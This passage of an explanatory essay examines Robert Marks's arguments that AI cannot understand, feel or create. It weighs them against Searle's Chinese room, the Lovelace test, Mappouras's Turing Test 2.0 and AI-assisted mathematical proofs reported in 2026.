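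In the version Marks gave on the radio, Searle sits in a room while people outside push questions in Chinese through the door. He can't read Chinese, but he searches filing cabinets until he finds a card that matches the question, copies out the answer filed with it and passes it back. To the people outside, the room seems to know Chinese, though Searle understands none of it. Marks says a chatbot is in the same position. Searle's underlying claim, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, is that syntax, the rules for handling symbols, is not enough for semantics, the symbols' meaning.

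One standard objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only part of the room. A single brain cell doesn't understand English either, so if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and cabinets. Searle answered that he could memorise all the rules and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply say the memorised rules would then form a second system inside his head, which would understand Chinese even though he didn't. Intuitions are weak evidence here, because a second system in his head and a rulebook good enough to answer any question in Chinese are both such strange ideas.

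The filing cabinets are also a poor picture of an LLM, which has to calculate its answers from patterns it has learned, much as Marks's network forecast demand for days it had never seen. In Mind Matters' podcast *AI Language Models* (2025), in which Marks took part, his colleague Eric Holloway called ChatGPT a huge library of lookup tables. Such a table could not exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of twenty words, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This difference between calculation and lookup doesn't refute Searle, who could do the same calculations by hand without learning Chinese. But it removes some of his argument's intuitive force, because people look up stored answers when they *don't* understand a question.

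Experts with no connection to the Center disagree about whether LLMs understand. In 2025 the Computer History Museum staged a debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on this question (Computer History Museum, *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025).

Part of the disagreement is over what "understanding" means. When Marks teaches, he uses the ordinary test of whether someone can apply what they have learned to new problems. He said in the 2025 podcast that ChatGPT had perfectly solved a problem from his graduate course on random processes, and he credited mathematical tools that its makers had added. Because his students could also use it for homework, he said he would set different problems in class without computers, where they would have to understand the material to apply it. *Non-Computable You* makes a similar point with a law student from the novel *The Paper Chase*, who has a photographic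 memory but fails because he can't use the facts he has memorised. By this test, a machine that applies what it has learned to new problems has understanding. Marks can still say that it has no conscious grasp of what it is doing, but that is a separate objection.

The difference matters because Searle's Chinese room assumes a machine that answers every question correctly. The argument, if it works, shows that such a machine could still lack understanding, but it gives no reason to expect wrong answers. Yet Marks also says in his book that AI will never replace attorneys, physicians, military strategists or design engineers, and in his 2026 letter he adds programmers and world leaders. Whether a doctor feels anything may matter to a patient who wants sympathy, but not to one who only wants the right diagnosis. Because Marks is predicting which tasks machines can do, he would need an argument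 like Penrose's, that there is something algorithms cannot do.

Calling the machine's work a simulation doesn't fix the argument either, because some simulations produce the real thing. Rapaport points out that a computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is good. A simulated calculation also gives a real answer, although a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Much professional work is more like the calculation than the storm.

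Marks has become careful about relying on AI's current mistakes. In the Beatrice Institute interview, he said that AI had long failed on sentences such as "I can't cut down that tree with this axe because it's too small", where the reader must work out that "it" means the axe. Current chatbots handle such sentences easily. In 2025 he warned against making much of ChatGPT's flaws because its makers would probably fix them, though he expected it to still lack understanding and creativity. The advice is sensible, but it also means that no improvement in a chatbot's answers could count against his claim about understanding.

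### Emotion and consciousness

Marks's claim about emotion is more clearly about experience. He says he can write a simple program that displays "I love you!" and draws a smiley face, but that the computer feels nothing. His other example is the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), who becomes affectionate when his adoptive mother switches on his love. Marks accepts that a machine might one day imitate love as convincingly, but denies that it would love anyone.

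In Mind Matters' *What Did the Computer Learn in the Chinese Room?* (2019), Marks also quotes the computer scientist David Gelernter on Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion. Gelernter wrote that the machine had no wants or fears and played "for the same reason a calculator adds or a toaster toasts", and Marks added that it had no mind.

Hardly anyone would disagree about Deep Blue or the smiley-face program, but simple programs are a poor guide to what complicated ones can do. Marks answers that adding complexity won't produce consciousness. He compares people who expect it to emerge from complicated code to a boy digging through a heap of manure, convinced there must be a pony in it. Marks is right that complexity alone is no reason to expect consciousness. But no single brain cell seems to be conscious, and most neuroscientists think that billions of them together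 produce a conscious person. To rule out anything similar in a machine, Marks has to show either that brains have some special physical property or that they don't produce the mind by themselves.

Marks's main target among theories of emergence is integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised and Christof Koch champions. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how far a system's parts work as a unified whole. Marks notes that 124 scholars called the theory pseudoscience in 2023. But it is an odd target for a critic of conscious AI, because Tononi and Koch agree with him about ordinary computers. Under their theory, a machine's physical structure determines whether it is conscious, so a program on a conventional computer would not be conscious however well it imitated a person.

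If training explains a chatbot's claim to have feelings, it also explains a denial, so what chatbots say about themselves does not help either side. Marks wrote *Grok Confesses* after a friend showed him a reply in which the chatbot Grok leaned towards his view of AI consciousness. He enjoyed the reply but warned readers that Grok did not understand it and was only following its training. He was less careful in The Science Dilemma's *Will AI Take Over Humanity?* (2025), a podcast recorded around the same time. He had asked ChatGPT how it would respond to being shut down everywhere, and when it answered that it had no feelings, he said that language models were being honest.

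His confidence also varied. In *Grok Confesses* he agreed that science is never settled and said he was willing to bet on being right. On the podcast he said there was "proof" that sentience, understanding and creativity are non-algorithmic, but didn't give one.

### Minding the Brain

When the radio host asked in 2022 where the non-computable part of a person comes from, Marks discussed the relation between mind and brain. *Minding the Brain* (2023), which he edited with Angus Menuge and Brian Krouse for the Discovery Institute's press, covers the same subject. Marks argues that the mind is more than the brain, and his letter lists neuroscience, abstract thought and near-death experiences as evidence. If he is right, a machine that copied everything the brain does would still lack part of the mind.

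One of his examples is a surgery for severe epilepsy that cuts the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Marks told the Beatrice Institute that if people were only "computers made of meat", the operation should produce two people, but the patient remains one. However, when researchers show an object only to the right half of such a patient's brain, the patient can pick it out by touch with the left hand but often can't name it, because speech usually depends on the left half. Cutting the connection therefore seems to divide some of the mind's abilities, which is hard to explain if the mind's unity doesn't depend on the brain.

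Even if the mind were more than the brain, that would not settle the argument about machines. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, yet he thinks a computer program could have it. Mind Matters (2022) discusses his disagreement with Penrose on this point. A non-physical mind might also be computable, because a soul might reason by steps that a computer could copy. Marks's evidence gives no reason to think that a soul could solve the halting problem.

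## The claim that AI cannot create, and AI's results from 2016 to 2026

Marks's claim that AI will never create is easier to check than his claims about emotion and consciousness, because creativity shows in what a person or machine produces, while nobody can directly observe whether a machine feels anything. The claim also supports his wider case that the mind is more than the brain. He has said that AI's inability to create is evidence for this, though not proof.

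The claim that machines cannot create goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing answered a century later that machines often took him by surprise. In *Artificial Intelligence Is No More Creative Than a Pencil*, an excerpt from *Non-Computable You*, Marks replies, correctly, that surprise is not enough to show creativity. A program can surprise its author through a bug, or because it has searched far more possibilities than the author could.

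### The Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, devised the Lovelace test with two colleagues. They meant it to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. Marks, in *Machines with Minds?*, another excerpt from the book, gives their three conditions in a note. A machine passes if:

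1. it produces some output;
2. it does so by a process it can repeat, not through a hardware fluke;
3. its designers, or someone with their knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

In the main text Marks also uses a looser standard, under which a program passes by doing "anything outside of what code was programmed to do". A program can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose engineers train a network to find tumours, and nobody can work out how it does so. The network meets the third condition but fails the looser standard, because it has done only what its makers built it to do. If a chess program started playing checkers and its engineers found out exactly why, it would pass the looser standard but fail the formal test.

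Another weakness of the formal test is that its three conditions do not require the output to be new or good. A network that mistook a bus for an ostrich would pass if nobody could find out why. Bringsjord told Marks in 2020 that the test needed updating because of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, he suggests an "ideal observer" who knows everything that went into the system. The machine would pass if its work seemed highly creative and even this observer could not explain how it was done.

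Whether a program passes then depends on what counts as an explanation. An observer who had the program, its weights and its input could recompute the output one multiplication at a time. No program can ever pass if that counts as an explanation, but some may have passed already if an explanation has to identify the ideas that led to the result.

### AlphaGo and the swarm

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. It made one move that experts called ingenious and unlike anything a human would play. Marks accepts that the programmers did not expect it. But they had trained AlphaGo to play a game with fixed rules, and it played that game, so he sees no creativity on the machine's part.

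The case is less clear under the formal conditions, because AlphaGo learned to play through a gradual process that its makers could not follow. Bringsjord conceded to Mind Matters that AI researchers could say their "black boxes" met one of his criteria. He still ruled AlphaGo out, arguing that Go is "intrinsically easy". A simple search through every line of play would find the perfect move, given enough time.

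That reasoning would also deny that mathematicians are creative. A simple search can find any formal proof by checking every string of symbols in order of length. This search would take too long to run in practice, but so would a complete search of Go. Yet Marks treats great proofs, such as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as clear examples of creativity.

Marks's second case comes from his own research. The Office of Naval Research hired him and Ben Thompson of Penn State to design swarms, groups of simple simulated creatures that each follow a few rules. A simulation shows what a given set of rules will do, but finding rules that produce a desired behaviour is harder, so Marks and Thompson had an evolutionary program try thousands of sets and keep the best.

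In one simulation, predators called "bullies" hunted prey called "dweebs" in a square room, and the program looked for rules that would keep the last dweeb alive as long as possible. It found a strategy nobody had written into the code, in which one dweeb led all the bullies round and round the room while the others huddled in a corner. When the bullies caught the decoy, the survivors scattered until another dweeb became the new one.

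Marks credits such results to the programmer "who chose the set of solutions to be explored". This is fair for the swarm. The simulation fails both standards because he and Thompson set the goal and the range of possible rules, and they could see afterwards why the decoy worked.

As a general rule, though, it gives too much credit for choosing the set. The set of all texts up to a million characters long contains most of the world's novels, but someone who defines that set has written none of them. The hard part is finding the good ones, which is why Marks's own measure, active information, compares a search with blind guessing.

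Marks has also said what would persuade him:

- AlphaGo beating all comers at Parcheesi, or playing checkers, with no further programming;
- AlphaGo trash-talking Sedol, or psychoanalysing him to gain an edge;
- dweebs attacking and killing a lone bully.

The last of these is a poor measure of creativity. The code gave dweebs no way to kill, so Marks could be certain they never would. A chess player is not uncreative for failing to make a move the rules forbid. Parcheesi is a much better example, because it tests whether a system can take on a task nobody prepared it for. Bringsjord wanted more than that. He told Marks that going from Go to checkers would be mere problem-solving, but that a good novel with no stored passages in it would impress him.

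### Language models and Mappouras's test

LLMs can explain the rules of Go and produce trash talk on request, but they learned from text that contains a great deal of both. Mind Matters similarly argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, had learned how words are positioned relative to one another, and that generating text from that was "the intent of the programmers".

Marks set out his view of later models in a 2025 podcast conversation with Georgios Mappouras, a Silicon Valley computer engineer. A sister podcast, Intelligent Design the Future, rebroadcast it as *Irreducible Intelligence* (2026). Marks said that LLMs had passed the Turing test, at least in a rudimentary way. He compared existing knowledge to a mountain that LLMs help people climb faster than anything else can. Creativity, he said, means adding to the top, as Newton did, and he did not think computers would ever do that.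 He also admitted that the Lovelace test was becoming hard to use, because an answer that looks original may already be in the training data, and nobody can check all of it.

Mappouras had designed a test, Turing Test 2.0, to deal with this problem. It has three rules:

1. The testers know what the system can already do.
2. They give it information from which it could work out how to do something new, but has not yet done so.
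3. They give it no other training or help.

The system passes if it works out the new ability and can then use it reliably. Suppose it can search a list only by checking each item in turn, and the testers tell it that the list is sorted. It should then work out that it can check the middle item, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. For a list of 1,000 items, this cuts the maximum number of checks from 1,000 to about ten.

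In his own trial, Mappouras used AI systems that could draw a clock and correctly say where the hands point at 6:30. But when he asked for a picture of a clock at 6:30, they drew the hands near ten past ten, the position in most advertising photographs. He said more pictures of clocks would fix this but would break the third rule. He also proposed a harder version of the test, in which a model learns only the physics of Newton's day and has to find the next advance by itself.

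No system had passed, and Mappouras saw no path to one that would, but he would not say "never". According to Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI*, he wanted a test that could recognise creativity in a machine if it ever appeared. He reasoned that if creativity is an algorithm, machines will eventually become creative.

Marks was more pessimistic. As evidence he cited model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. This is a real problem when a model learns from its own output indiscriminately. But in Go or formal mathematics the rules determine which attempts succeeded, so a system can learn from those and discard the rest.

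### The Riemann hypothesis

In the same conversation, Marks proposed his own test, in which an AI would have to solve a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. The solution to such a problem cannot be in the AI's training data. He named the twin prime conjecture, the Collatz conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and said that an AI solution to any of them would be "indisputable proof that AI was creative". Mappouras agreed.

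AI met that standard within about a year. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many prime numbers there are below a given number n, and the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of n. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that it runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

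Marks could still ask how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement that he had found the proof "working with Claude". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because this was a partnership, the case is a little less clear-cut than the one Marks described.

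Humans contributed less to some other results. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins every point in a network. Their method takes time proportional to the size of the network and uses no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked and simplified the work. By Marks's reasoning this result should count as creative too, since the training data doesn't contain the solution to an open problem in computer science either.

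On the same day, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both have an enormous number of terms, but the determinant can be calculated with a shortcut. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

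The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). For an n-by-n grid, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)),

where c is some positive constant. A shortcut would need only about n^k operations for some fixed k. With logarithms to base 2, n^k is the same as 2^(k·log n), and c·(log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k·log n however large k is. So no fixed power of n is enough.

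The proof uses familiar tools, including diagonalization, which Turing used to show that no program can solve the halting problem. But specialists had those tools for decades without finding the proof, and it makes almost no use of the algebraic geometry that researchers in a well-known programme had hoped would succeed. Using old tools does not make a proof uncreative, and Marks himself notes that Newton stood on the shoulders of giants.

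Some of the AI proofs also contain new inventions. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper horribly written, but said it introduces "a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information unlike those that researchers in the field normally use.

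Marks's latest public statement on AI and creativity appears to be his January 2026 letter to the IEEE society, ten months before the Riemann proof. It is therefore unclear whether he accepts the proof as the evidence he asked for.

### Unfamiliar games and routine research

Marks also told Mappouras that, as far as he knew, no AI had passed former Google researcher François Chollet's intelligence test. In Chollet's puzzles, the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games, so it resembles Marks's Parcheesi example. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

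The lower score is fairer to use here, because people supplied the adaptation. Mappouras also objects that practice improves anyone's score on such puzzles without making them more intelligent. But people get better at new games by playing other games, and Marks asked only that the machine play a game it had not been programmed for.

The evidence from less spectacular work is more favourable to Marks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Hector Zenil of King's College London had reached a similar view using a different test, which he described in an interview with Nautilus, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). The models his team tested did badly as problems of the same type became more complex, and he concluded that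 they were patching together things they had seen before. But he also said that some AI systems had proved long-standing problems "in a very creative way", which he credited partly to the logic-based tools connected to them.

Fortnow also doubts AI's originality. In his 2026 Computational Complexity post *Another Step Towards Optiland*, he writes that P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He admits in the post that in 2022 he didn't foresee AI finding proofs at all.

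These findings are good evidence that AI is not reliably creative. They are much weaker evidence that it will never be creative, because a single creative result is enough to refute that claim. Mappouras likewise requires people to show the ability only once.

### Whether anyone can explain the results

The third condition of the Lovelace test concerns how the machine produced its output, not why a proof works. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof, of a weaker form of the hypothesis, that human experts had worked through. They could then explain the mathematics, but understanding the proof would not be enough to explain how the model found it.

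People do not yet have even a readable proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he described it as an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

The designers know how they trained their models, but they don't know in any detail how a model reaches a particular idea. Jack Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, although researchers are making progress with tools that translate its internal activity into text. Fortnow similarly writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do".

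If an explanation has to identify the ideas behind a result, the 2026 proofs probably meet the third condition. But better tools could one day show how Claude reached its crucial suggestion, and the suggestion would then no longer count as creative under the formal test, even though it hadn't changed. Neuroscientists might similarly learn how a novelist's brain produces a sentence, and few people would conclude that the novelist had never been creative. The condition depends on what observers know at the time, so it is a poor definition of creativity in both machines and people.

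### What counts as programmed

Marks's other standard gives him a better defence. AlphaGo's makers trained it to play Go, so playing Go well was part of the program. Today's companies train models to solve almost every kind of problem, including mathematical ones. A model that proves a theorem or learns a new game has done what its makers intended, as AlphaGo did. On this view, the achievement is enormous, but the creativity belongs to the people who designed the training.

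This defence can cover even unplanned results. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had reached a result in number theory while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and called the result an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Marks could say that Claude was still doing mathematics, as its makers had trained it to do.

Under this defence, nothing a general-purpose system does could ever count as creative. The more kinds of work its makers train it for, the more of its output they "programmed", until even a great novel or a new theory of physics would count as following instructions. AlphaGo's game of Parcheesi would no longer be a useful example either, since the makers of a general game-player would have intended it to play Parcheesi. No evidence could then disprove the claim that AI cannot create, but only because of how Marks had defined "create".

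The same rule gives the wrong answer when applied to people. Universities train mathematicians to prove theorems, yet Wiles, not his teachers, gets the credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Marks would say that Wiles had a flash of genius, an idea that comes to someone without their knowing its source, and that no algorithm can have one. But people also recognise faces without knowing how they do it, and that doesn't rule out an algorithm. Anthropic's engineers can't say exactly where Claude's ideas come from either. To treat Wiles and Claude differently, Marks has to assume that human minds are not computable, which is the conclusion he wants to use creativity to support.

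The defence also conflicts with what Marks told Mappouras. Companies were already training LLMs to do mathematics in 2025, and Marks said in that conversation that LLMs could solve differential equations. He still said that solving a famous open problem would be indisputable proof of creativity, and he made no exception for systems trained to solve problems.
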